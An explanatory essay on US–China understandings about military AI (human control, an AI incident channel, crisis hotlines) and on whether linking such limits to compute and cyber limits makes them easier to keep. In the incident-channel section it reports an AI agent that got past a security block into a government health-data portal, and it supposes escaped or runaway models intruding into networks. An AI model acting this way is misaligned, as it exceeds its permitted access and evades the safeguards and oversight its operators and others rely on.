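# US–China agreements on military AI and their links to limits on compute and offensive cyber operations

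## What would a US–China agreement on military AI limit, and what does linkage mean?

In the third week of November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese companies' access to the computing power used for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A few days later, after President Donald Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said this understanding had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. It is unclear whether an agreement on how armies use AI can be kept separate from competition over the computing power needed to build it.

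Military AI is AI that armed forces use for intelligence, planning, command, weapons or cyber operations. Part of its appeal is speed. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says that China's People's Liberation Army has sought to use it to act faster than its adversaries. (SI, for "super intelligence", has been the US government's term for AI since September 2026.)

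Arms control is an agreement between rivals that restrains the weapons they hold, develop or use. "Military AI" covers everything from forecasting spare-parts demand to guiding missiles, so a workable limit has to apply to something narrower. The three areas that matter most between Washington and Beijing are autonomous weapons and the human control over them, the computing power used to train AI models, and offensive cyber operations. A limit on autonomous weapons would restrict a use of AI, a limit on training compute would restrict an input to it, and a limit on cyber operations would restrict an act, whatever tools the attacker used.

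### A use, an input and an act

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. For example, a loitering munition might be a drone that circles over a stretch of front, compares its camera images with stored patterns of military vehicles, and dives on a match. A person chose the search area and launch time, but not the vehicle. Under a limit on autonomous weapons, both armies could still own the drone, the camera and probably the recognition software, but they could not let the drone complete an attack on its own.

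That restriction is usually called human control, a requirement that a person make or approve a decision. Governments and experts disagree about how much involvement is enough, and the answer changes what a limit forbids. The loitering munition would be allowed if a person only had to order each operation, but not if a person had to approve each target. Even when approval is required, an officer who has ten seconds and a single recommendation on a screen gives it mostly by not objecting. Liao similarly told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

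Negotiators can also narrow the range of decisions an agreement covers. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that cooperative agreements might have more potential where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than elsewhere in either field. A rule that only a person may decide to launch a nuclear weapon would cover very few decisions, all of them grave, and would not restrict loitering munitions.

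Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models. Training is the long calculation that sets a model's internal numbers from data, and running a model means using it after training. Training compute is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run. For example, if ten thousand chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second and achieve 40% of that in practice, they deliver about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Half as many chips running for twice as long deliver the same total, so a limit on FLOP is different from a limit on the number of chips.

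An intelligence service might use such a run to train a model that reads satellite images, radio intercepts and ship movements together and warns that a fleet is preparing to sail. A limit on training compute would cap the size of the run, or the stock of chips behind it, but would not restrict how the service used any model it could build under the cap. If the two governments agreed on such a limit, it would bind both. An export control, by contrast, is one government's ban or licence requirement on supplying listed goods or services to foreign users. The American rule of November 2026 is an export control. It holds back Chinese companies, does not need Beijing's consent, and does not limit what American companies train.

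An offensive cyber operation is an intrusion into another party's computer systems to cause disruption or damage, or to prepare for it. For example, a military unit might break into the software that runs a port's cranes and leave code that can stop them when the other side wants to load troops. This counts as an offensive operation even before the code is used. If the unit only copied the loading schedule, that would be espionage, which most discussions of limits treat separately. An engineer who finds the intruder may be unable to tell which it is, because the way in is often the same.

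A limit on offensive cyber operations would forbid either all such attacks or attacks on listed targets such as hospitals, power grids or the systems that control nuclear forces. AI is relevant because a model that finds flaws in software and writes working code can speed up an intrusion, but the limit would apply equally to attacks by human hackers working without AI.

### Why the areas touch

All three areas use the same chips and, increasingly, the same models. Both are dual-use, meaning they serve civilian and military purposes. An advanced AI chip multiplies large tables of numbers in the same way for a weather forecast, a shopping site and a system that recognises tanks.

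The case for the American chip controls rests on this property. In its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, argues that access to enough computing power allows a company to train and run models that could support cyber-espionage, cyber-disruption, and the development of weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons. On that view, a single large stock of chips could support both weapons development and cyber operations.

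The same text shows how hard it is to separate the purposes, because a regulator cannot tell from a chip what it will be used for. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore sorts mostly by customer and quantity. It requires a licence for chips for data centres that provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. It exempts one use, the commercial recommender systems that online shops and social media companies run, because it judges that they do not pose the same threat. To enforce that exemption, somebody has to find out what the rented chips are calculating, and an inspector under an agreed limit on training would need much the same information.

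General-purpose models are easier than chips to turn from civilian to military use, because nobody has to build a new model for the new purpose. A model that reads computer code well can find flaws for a defender to repair or an attacker to exploit. A model that labels objects in aerial photographs can count wheat fields or tanks. Training the model is expensive, but adapting it to a military task may take comparatively little data and compute, and copying it costs almost nothing.

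Bessent himself treated the commercial AI race as part of cyber defence. In the interview in which he separated human control from competition, he also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, The Straits Times reported. He said attackers were already using those models.

Limits on military AI and limits on compute overlap unevenly. The recognition software in a loitering munition has to fit on a small processor inside the drone, and an army can probably train it with far less compute than a leading general-purpose model requires. A cap on the largest training runs might therefore not affect it. A model that plans a military campaign or searches foreign networks for unknown flaws is more likely to come from a very large run.

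### Declarations, confidence-building measures and verified limits

In any area, agreements can bind governments tightly or hardly at all. A declaration states a principle or an intention but provides no way to check whether it is followed. A confidence-building measure, such as a hotline or a notification, reduces misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. A verified limit restricts what the parties may hold or do and gives each a way to check whether the other complies.

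The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* discusses nuclear examples of declarations, confidence-building measures and binding limits. In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and the Russian president Vladimir Putin issued a declaration reaffirming that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The United States and Russia have agreed to notify each other in advance of certain missile launches, and China and Russia have a similar agreement. These are confidence-building measures because they don't require any country to give up missiles. New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, set binding limits on strategic nuclear forces, including a ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and provided for inspections and data exchanges to verify them.

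Not every agreement moves through these categories in order. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that all three countries could voluntarily promise to stay under the old ceiling of 700, which China would be unlikely to exceed anyway. Such a promise would go beyond a declaration of principle because it sets a number, but without inspections, each country would still have to rely on trust and on what its own intelligence services could observe.

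The Shenzhen understanding on military AI, as Bessent described it, is a declaration. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it will work. The incident channel is a confidence-building measure. The two leaders agreed in September 2026 to set up this US–China line for warnings about serious AI incidents, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A message on that line might keep an accident with an AI system from looking like an attack, but it would not remove any weapons, chips or hacking units.

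A verified limit requires much more. Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party keeps its commitments. The evidence has to show whether the party's declaration is true, whether anything relevant was left out of it, and whether a suspicious finding is a violation or has an innocent explanation. Counting the missiles at a known base shows only whether the declaration is true, since there may be a second base that nobody has mentioned. The other side also needs the answers early enough to respond before the cheater gains an advantage.

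Compliance is hard to verify for a different reason in each of the three areas. A software update can allow a drone that needed a person's approval to attack without it, and the drone looks the same from outside before and after. Inspectors could count chips and data centres, but the count would not show what the chips had computed. The victim of a successful cyber intrusion may not notice it, and if they do, somebody still has to show who did it. Inspectors who read a weapon's targeting software also learn how to fool it, so a government may refuse checks even when it intends to comply.

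### Linkage, de-linking and displacement

Linkage means making agreement or compliance on one issue depend on agreement or compliance on another. The word covers several practices that work differently.

In a package, governments negotiate several issues together and settle all of them or none. For example, the United States and China might sign a single agreement in which both promise to require human approval for every strike and to cap their largest training runs. Each could then accept a clause it disliked to get one it wanted.

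A government can also make one issue a condition for another. For example, Beijing might refuse to discuss autonomous weapons until Washington withdrew its chip rule. One side can impose such a condition alone, and the condition may never appear in any agreement because it serves no purpose once the talks begin.

Linkage can also come after signature, when a government suspends one agreement in response to conduct elsewhere. For example, the United States might find Chinese code in its power grid and stop answering the incident channel, even though China had used the channel as promised. (If China had abused the channel, Washington's refusal to answer would be ordinary reciprocity, because no second issue would be involved.) A similar step could occur in trade. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, China's Commerce Ministry threatened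 countermeasures against the chip rule in the same month that China's suspension of a ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States was due to expire. If Beijing reinstated the ban in response to the rule, it would be withdrawing a concession on minerals because of American conduct on chips.

De-linking, the opposite of linkage, separates an issue from others so that governments can reach or keep an agreement on it alone. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip export controls stayed out of the talks when Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in September 2026. Governments can also de-link compliance. The European Council on Foreign Relations notes that the United States and Russia still carry out a range of measures against nuclear accidents and misunderstandings that they negotiated during the cold war,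 even though New START has lapsed.

Governments choose linkage and de-linking. Displacement is the movement of competition from a limited area into an unlimited one, and it may follow from a limit without anyone having planned it. If both armies gave up autonomous weapons and moved the money and engineers into offensive cyber units, they would be keeping the agreement while still competing in cyber operations.

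Displacement, in which an army shifts its effort into an area the agreement does not limit, is easy to confuse with circumvention, in which a party gets the restricted thing by other means. The chip trade gives an example of circumvention. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that US rules already restricted exports of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but that those companies could still rent the computing power of chips in somebody else's data centre, a practice called remote access, and that the law on doing so through third countries was less settled. The stated purpose of the November rule is to prevent this, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A better-drafted rule can prevent circumvention, at least for a while, but it does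 much less against displacement, because an army that moves its effort elsewhere has broken no rule.

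## What have the United States and China agreed so far?

Since November 2023, the United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI, to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, and to set up a line for warnings about AI incidents. American officials say the two leaders also agreed in Shenzhen to keep people involved in major military operations. Neither government has yet accepted a precise limit on military AI.

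How strongly each of these statements shows agreement depends partly on its form. A joint text, issued by both governments, leaves little room for dispute about what they agreed. After most summits, though, each government publishes its own summary of the meeting, called a readout. If the same sentence appears in both readouts, officials have almost certainly negotiated it. If a claim appears only in one official's remarks to the press, the other government does not have to confirm or deny it. The two governments do not appear to have published any joint text on AI, so readers have to compare the separate accounts to work out what they agreed.

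### San Francisco, Geneva and Lima

President Joe Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023, and their governments then agreed to open official talks on AI. According to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a review of AI diplomacy by China's state broadcaster, officials held the first session in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and discussed the technology's risks and its global governance. The session produced no commitment on either topic.

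Biden and Xi met again in November 2024, in Lima. This time both governments' readouts included the same two points. The leaders affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that the two countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The sentence on nuclear weapons is still the most definite statement the two governments have made on military AI. It concerns a single decision, whether to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published it. Neither gave up much by agreeing to it, since in both countries that decision already belongs to the top political leadership.

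The Lima commitment calls for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it doesn't cover the steps before that decision. If an AI system combined radar and satellite data and wrongly reported incoming missiles, a president could order retaliation based on that report without breaking the commitment. The leaders also didn't say what human control requires or offer each other a way to verify it. Their second point, on prudence, is too vague to test.

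### Beijing and Washington, 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two sides agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, much as Biden and Xi had in 2023, which suggests that the Geneva talks had lapsed. CCTV News quotes Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, as saying that the two countries also reached an understanding in principle that month on an incident channel.

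The two governments described the Beijing summit differently. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), presented it as a set of agreements that would give businesses and consumers more confidence. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the readouts for the Council on Foreign Relations and concluded that Washington was promoting deals while Beijing was promoting a doctrine. The accounts also differed in substance. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) notes that the American fact sheet claimed agreement on the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea, which Chinese statements did not affirm. So even in May, one government's list of agreements did not reliably show what the other would acknowledge.

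The texts from Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September are much more consistent with each other. The American text is another fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the fact sheet announced a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

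Xinhua, China's state news agency, lists eight points of consensus in *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026). The seventh is nearly a translation of the American wording and includes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a next session in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent had focused on the channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit.

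Even so, the two sides did not fully agree on what to call the technology. The White House reported that both leaders would use the term "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The Chinese list of eight points kept to "artificial intelligence". The name matters little, but the White House had again reported as agreed something that Beijing had only acknowledged.

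The September texts require the two countries to hold talks but do not restrict anything. The published wording does not mention armed forces, training runs, chips or cyber operations. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

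Chinese officials and experts described the September outcome more ambitiously. Li Yan directs research on technology and cybersecurity at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank. Li's commentary on the visit, *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, quotes Xi's remark at the White House that both countries have the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. It also proposes a system for risk warnings and incident notifications, and red lines for high-risk conduct. Neither government has adopted the red lines.

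Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026) reports that, during the same visit, the two armed forces separately agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The published wording does not connect this memorandum to AI. Bessent, a finance official, led the American work on the AI channel, while defence officials are negotiating the memorandum. An accident with a military AI system, such as a drone that strays over a Chinese warship and does not respond to its operator, could fall under either arrangement, and the governments have not said which.

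### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent, an American official, claimed on the business channel CNBC that the two leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions beyond the use of nuclear weapons. This is more specific than Lima's general point about prudence, but he worded it in more than one way, and the versions differ in what they would cover.

According to The Straits Times, Bessent said in one sentence that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first wording would cover a loitering munition's choice of target, while the last would cover only the order to launch an offensive. A person could also be "involved" without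 approving anything. Udinmwen notes that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation would be enough.

Trump's remarks were broader and vaguer. On the day of the meeting, he told NBC that he and Xi both thought it would be good to set at least minimal restrictions on AI. When the interviewer asked what the minimum was, Trump said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026) in *特朗普：APEC之行意義重大 周五將白宮召開記者會*, published by the Hong Kong news site HK01. He told Fox News that the two countries would work together on reasonable rules for AI for safety reasons, according to UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*.

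The following day, in the White House briefing room, Trump said that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, describes this as new for a president who had insisted that regulation would hold back American innovation. It adds that nobody has announced what the guardrails would look like, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply. In the remarks these outlets reported, Trump did not link the guardrails to the military.

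The official Chinese account is *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), a Xinhua dispatch that China's internet regulator republished. In it, Xi says that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. He does not mention military decisions, major operations or guardrails. His statement on AI appears among the points he "stressed", not in the later paragraph on what both sides agreed. That paragraph contains one undertaking, to draw up an action plan for what the governments call their constructive relationship of strategic stability. In the dispatch, Trump calls for more cooperation in agriculture, energy and "super intelligence".

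Xi's words in Shenzhen are weak evidence of a new agreement on military AI, because he had used almost the same words on the White House lawn in September, when nobody claimed there was such an agreement. In Lima, China had also shown it could publish a specific sentence about human control of a military decision when it had agreed to one. A reader could still take Xi's words as support for Bessent, since military AI must remain under human control if all AI must, and Beijing has not contradicted the American account. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) sets the two men's statements side by side under a headline that merges them.

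The attendance list also gives some reason for caution. UDN names seven American officials, including the secretaries of state, commerce and the treasury, and eight Chinese officials, including the foreign and finance ministers. It lists no defence official from either country. Leaders can agree on a principle without military officials present, but someone in the armed forces would have to turn it into orders.

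The two leaders probably discussed keeping humans in charge, and Bessent's summary is more specific than anything Beijing has published. It is unclear whether Beijing thinks it made a commitment on military operations. The American record of the understanding appears to be entirely spoken, whereas the White House issued written fact sheets after the May and September summits.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the summit of the Group of 20 (G20) large economies in Miami, which would be their fourth meeting of the year and another chance to put an agreement in writing. CNN's *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実* quotes a trade lawyer in Hong Kong who thinks the new chip rule has made the truce between the two countries more fragile. The action plan would be a natural place for an agreed sentence on military AI, although neither side has said that it will contain one. As of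 the end of November, they had announced no further agreement on military AI.

### What the incident channel still lacks

The incident channel is the commitment most likely to have practical effects soon, but its published terms are only one sentence long, and it is unclear whether the channel is operating yet. Rudd told CCTV News in early October that, as he understood it, the channel was already running. On 10 November, however, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. Officials may have exchanged contact details but not yet settled the procedures.

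In the same speech, to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the wider dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, The Straits Times reports. He also wanted to prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems. The channel is meant for emergencies, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

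The channel's uses would depend on who staffs it. Finance ministry officials could handle a slow exchange about a faulty commercial model. A warning that a military system is behaving unpredictably near Taiwan would have to reach a duty officer within minutes, at any hour, and that officer would need the technical knowledge to understand it and the authority to act.

The governments also have not said which events call for a warning. Berkowitz noted this gap the day after the September summit, and two incidents that CCTV News describes show why it is awkward to fill. In the first, which the American network CNN reported in September, a US military intelligence analyst used a chatbot that misidentified a merchant ship's cargo, and the analyst then reported that the ship was carrying nuclear material. American forces had begun preparing to board it when an officer rechecked the report and found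 out how the analyst had produced it. If the ship had been Chinese, Beijing would have wanted to hear about the mistake, but Washington would have had to volunteer an intelligence failure that had harmed nobody. A threshold based on actual damage would exclude this case, while one based on what might have happened would include it along with many trivial errors.

The other incident involves a private company, the American developer OpenAI. In June 2026 one of its AI agents, while gathering medical data, got past a security block and into an Australian government health-data portal. OpenAI noticed only during a review in August, and told Australia on 10 September. A line between governments could not have shortened most of that delay, because officials cannot warn each other about an incident the company has not yet discovered. For the channel to be quick, each government would also need a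 domestic rule requiring developers to look for such incidents and report them promptly.

To be useful to defenders, a warning would have to include technical details, such as the network addresses a runaway agent is using and the software flaws it exploits. The other side could also learn from those details what the model can do and which flaws remain unfixed, so officials will be tempted to send as little as possible.

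According to EconoTimes, Bessent said that either side should be able to use the line to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. His description leaves out what may be the line's most valuable use, which is asking the other side to explain an incident. For example, Chinese engineers might find an intruder in a power grid and be unable to tell whether it is an escaped American model or an American military unit. They would want a truthful answer before their leaders chose a response, but the published terms do not oblige either side to reply.

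### Hotlines and encounter rules

Supporters of the channel have compared it to the Moscow–Washington hotline. CCTV News quotes Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, on the idea of something like a "red telephone" between the two countries. The original hotline was an encrypted telegraph link rather than a telephone. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on it in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their leaders could reach each other, and opened it that August. The memorandum behind it specified the circuits and obliged each government to deliver messages promptly to its head of government, but no comparable text has been published for the AI channel.

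The two countries have a discouraging record of crisis communication. Their first standing arrangement, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, provides for regular meetings between naval and air officers. In April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, the American crew made an emergency landing, and the US embassy in Beijing spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials by telephone. The governments later added a direct line between their defence ministries. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in the Biden White House, complained in 2021 that when Americans had used the hotlines, the phone had rung for hours in an empty room.

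The lines have been least dependable during political disputes. In August 2022, Beijing suspended the military hotline after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *美国和中国同意发展危机沟通机制*, citing the *South China Morning Post*. In February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, which the Pentagon said Beijing declined. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore the military channel, but UA.News reports that they have made little use of it since.

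Rules for encounters between the two militaries have a similar record. In November 2014 the two defence departments agreed on rules of behaviour for warships that meet at sea, and a year later they extended them to aircraft. Crews are supposed to keep a safe distance, identify themselves and avoid provocative manoeuvres, but the rules are not legally binding. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the preceding decade.

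Chinese officials see this differently. The defence minister, Li Shangfu, argued at a conference in Singapore in June 2023 that the way to prevent such accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from other countries' territory. On that view, rules and hotlines mostly make it safer for American forces to operate where Beijing does not want them, and refusing a call denies them that reassurance.

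Beijing suspended the hotline in 2022 to punish American conduct over Taiwan, not because the hotline had been misused. It thus linked an agreement it had already signed to a separate dispute. Nothing in the published terms of the AI channel protects it from the same treatment. When relations are calm, a warning about a misbehaving commercial model would probably get through, because both sides would gain from it and neither would lose face by using the channel. The channel is much less certain to work in a crisis over Taiwan, when an AI system's mistake would be most dangerous.

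There are some signs that military communication is improving. In October 2025 the two defence ministers agreed to set up more military communication channels, and in the summer of 2026 the regional commanders, Admiral Samuel Paparo and General Yang Zhibin, met in Canada for the first talks at their level in two years. A working group on crisis communication and prevention met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. UA.News calls this the group's first meeting, but Kommersant's *SCMP*, a Russian summary of another *South China Morning Post* report, says the Chinese defence ministry counted it as the fourth.

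The memorandum that the armed forces promised in September is progressing slowly, and this time the United States seems to be the hesitant side. Kommersant reports that China proposed the memorandum and wants it, while the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about how much it should cover. Experts in the same report consider the working group rather junior and say that existing arrangements, including the 1998 maritime agreement, suit collisions at sea or in the air but not a large strategic crisis. The Chinese readout from Shenzhen did not mention the memorandum.

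### The commitments side by side

CBS News reported that both governments had confirmed in September that they would speed up work on military crisis communication. The table therefore includes the memorandum, even though neither government has published its text.

| Commitment | Form | Definition | Verification | Link to compute or cyber limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official talks on AI (San Francisco, November 2023; Geneva, May 2024) | Separate readouts | Broad topics only | None | None |
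| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Lima, November 2024) | Same point in both readouts | Names one decision; "control" undefined | None | None |
| Prudent and responsible military AI (Lima, November 2024) | Same point in both readouts | None | None | None |
| Renewed AI dialogue (Beijing, May 2026) | Chinese state media's account | None | None | None stated |
| Super Intelligence Dialogue (Washington, September 2026) | Matching sentences in separate texts | "Risks and benefits"; each side uses its own name for the technology | None | None in the published terms |
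| Incident channel (Washington, September 2026) | Matching sentences in separate texts | "Incident" undefined | None; no published duty to warn or reply | Could carry a warning about an AI-driven intrusion, but does not limit intrusions |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication (promised September 2026) | Statements by both governments; no published text | US agencies disagree about its scope | None published | None published |
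| Human involvement in major military operations (Shenzhen, November 2026) | Bessent's spoken account | "Major" and "involved" undefined | None | None; Bessent kept it apart from competition over AI |
| "Joint guardrails" on AI (Shenzhen, November 2026) | Trump's spoken account | None; Trump said definitions did not come up | None | None stated |
| AI to remain under human control (Shenzhen, November 2026) | Xi's words in the Chinese readout | None | None | None |
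| Action plan for the wider relationship (Shenzhen, November 2026) | Chinese readout, as agreed by both sides | Contents unpublished | None published | None published |

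## When does joining two issues make an agreement easier to keep?

The AI commitments that the United States and China have made so far stand alone, but if the two governments later negotiate real limits, they could link those limits to one another. Scholars of negotiation give two reasons to link issues. Linking may let governments reach a deal when they could not agree on either issue alone. It may also hold them to the deal, because a government that cheats in one area would lose cooperation in all of them.

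A package that is easy to sign may still be tempting to break, so it helps to keep these claims apart. Conconi (2018), in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*, a survey of economic research, uses separate terms for them. Negotiation linkage means bargaining over several issues at once, and enforcement linkage means answering a violation in one area with punishment in another. Governments can use either without the other. Washington and Beijing could trade a concession on compute for one on weapons, sign both, and then enforce each agreement separately. (Conconi also describes participation linkage, in which governments threaten sanctions in one area to bring a country into an agreement in another. A threat to tighten the chip rule unless China joined a weapons agreement would be an example.)

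### Reaching a deal

Talks on a single issue often fail because the agreement would leave one side worse off. Suppose that under a cap on training runs, Washington would lose 2 units of value and Beijing would gain 5, and that under a ban on cyberattacks against power grids, Washington would gain 6 and Beijing would lose 3. These numbers, like those in the examples below, are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Washington would refuse a deal on the cap alone, and Beijing would refuse one on the ban alone. If they sign both, Washington gains 4 and Beijing gains 2, because each side gains more on one issue than it loses on the other.

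Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, based this argument on the economic theory of exchange. They contrasted it with most of the well-known linkage proposals of their time, in which a country would use its strength in one area to seek concessions in another. Such linkage need not benefit both sides. Washington could use its chip controls in either way, by offering to relax them in return for something it wants or by threatening to tighten them until it gets it.

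Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, showed that adding issues can create or widen the range of agreements both sides would accept, but can also shrink or eliminate it. Suppose Beijing insists that the package also include repeal of the American rule on remote access to chips, which would leave Washington 7 worse off and Beijing 3 better off. Washington would then lose 3 overall and reject the package, although both sides would have gained from the smaller one. Beijing could in principle pay Washington the difference in cash, but Conconi notes that governments rarely settle such differences with money.

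Larger packages also take longer to negotiate. Carraro and Marchiori (2004) note in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* that early work by Tollison and Willett and by Sebenius stressed this problem. Conconi adds that it grows with the number of countries as well as the number of issues, which helps explain why linkage is more common in regional trade agreements than in worldwide ones. An American–Chinese package would avoid part of the problem because it would involve only two governments. But weapons officers, chip specialists and intelligence services would still need to agree on one text, and a dispute over any clause could delay the rest.

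### Keeping it

No court can make the United States or China honour an arms control agreement, so each will keep it only while it does at least as well by complying as by cheating. Theorists usually describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. If the two sides face the same choice year after year, each can respond to cheating by ending its own cooperation, and the prospect of losing future benefits may deter both from cheating.

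Let g be the one-time gain from cheating and L the yearly benefit that the cheater loses once cooperation ends. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of one unit of benefit next year. A government with a low d cares little about the future, or doubts that the agreement will last anyway. Next year's cooperation is then worth L × d today, the year after that is worth L × d², and so on. These terms add up to L × d/(1 − d), so cheating does not pay as long as

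g ≤ L × d/(1 − d).

This assumes that the other side discovers the cheating after a year and then stops cooperating for good. Each government has to meet the condition with its own values. For simplicity, suppose both have the same values and d is 0.8. The factor d/(1 − d) is then 4, so the future of an agreement is worth four times its yearly benefit.

| Limits in the agreement | Yearly benefit, L | Gain from cheating, g | Value of the future, 4 × L | Result |
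|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 3 | 4 | 12 | Holds |
| Compute | 2 | 12 | 8 | Fails |
| Cyber operations | 1 | 10 | 4 | Fails |
| Weapons and compute | 5 | 16 | 20 | Holds |
| Weapons and cyber | 4 | 14 | 16 | Holds |
| Compute and cyber | 3 | 22 | 12 | Fails |
| All three | 6 | 26 | 24 | Fails |

The compute limit fails alone because cheating brings 12 and future cooperation is worth only 8. The weapons limit holds alone because cheating brings 4 and future cooperation is worth 12. If a breach of either limit ends both, a government that cheats on one loses future cooperation on both, which is worth 20. Since it will lose both agreements anyway, it might as well cheat on both, but that brings only 16, so the linked agreement holds.

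The weapons limit has 8 to spare, which could cover the shortfall of 4 in compute or the shortfall of 6 in cyber, but not both. When the governments put all three limits in one package, cheating becomes worthwhile and all three fail, including the weapons limit, which would have survived alone.

McGinnis (1986), in *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, proved the favourable half of this result for repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Players who link several games can cooperate in some games where cooperation would not be rational if each were played alone. The best-known version concerns cartels. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, asked when meeting in several markets makes it easier for firms to avoid competing on price. Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade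 Commission, illustrates their reasoning with two firms and two markets. If the firms treat the markets separately, keeping prices high requires a d of at least 0.5 in the first and about 0.71 in the second. If a price cut in either market sets off a price war in both, a d of 0.62 is enough to keep prices high in both.

Joining two issues gains nothing when the ratio of L to g is the same in each. For example, suppose the two governments negotiate a limit on training runs with an L of 2 and a g of 12, and a limit on chip stocks with an L of 1 and a g of 6. Neither limit holds alone, because the punishment is 8 against a temptation of 12 for the first, and 4 against 6 for the second. When they are joined, the punishment is 12 and the temptation is 18, so the punishment is still only two-thirds of the temptation. Joining the limits would also gain nothing if both already held alone. Bernheim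 and Whinston called this the irrelevance result. Conconi's version for governments is that linking enforcement gains nothing when the governments are alike, the issues are alike, and what happens on one issue does not affect the value of the other.

A package therefore needs at least one agreement that both sides value and have little to gain from breaking. Two agreements that are equally tempting to cheat on cannot support each other. An agreement with a small L adds little support even if nobody wants to break it. The incident channel might be an example in calm times, because a government that expects to use it rarely will not give up a secret training run to keep it.

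### When the areas affect one another

The sums in the table treat the three areas as separable, meaning that a government's gains or losses in one do not depend on the others. That is doubtful for military AI. A government that hid a large stock of chips could use them to train a model for cyber operations, so breaking both limits might bring more than the sum of the separate gains. If cheating on weapons and compute together brought 21 instead of 16, for example, the agreement pairing them would fail.

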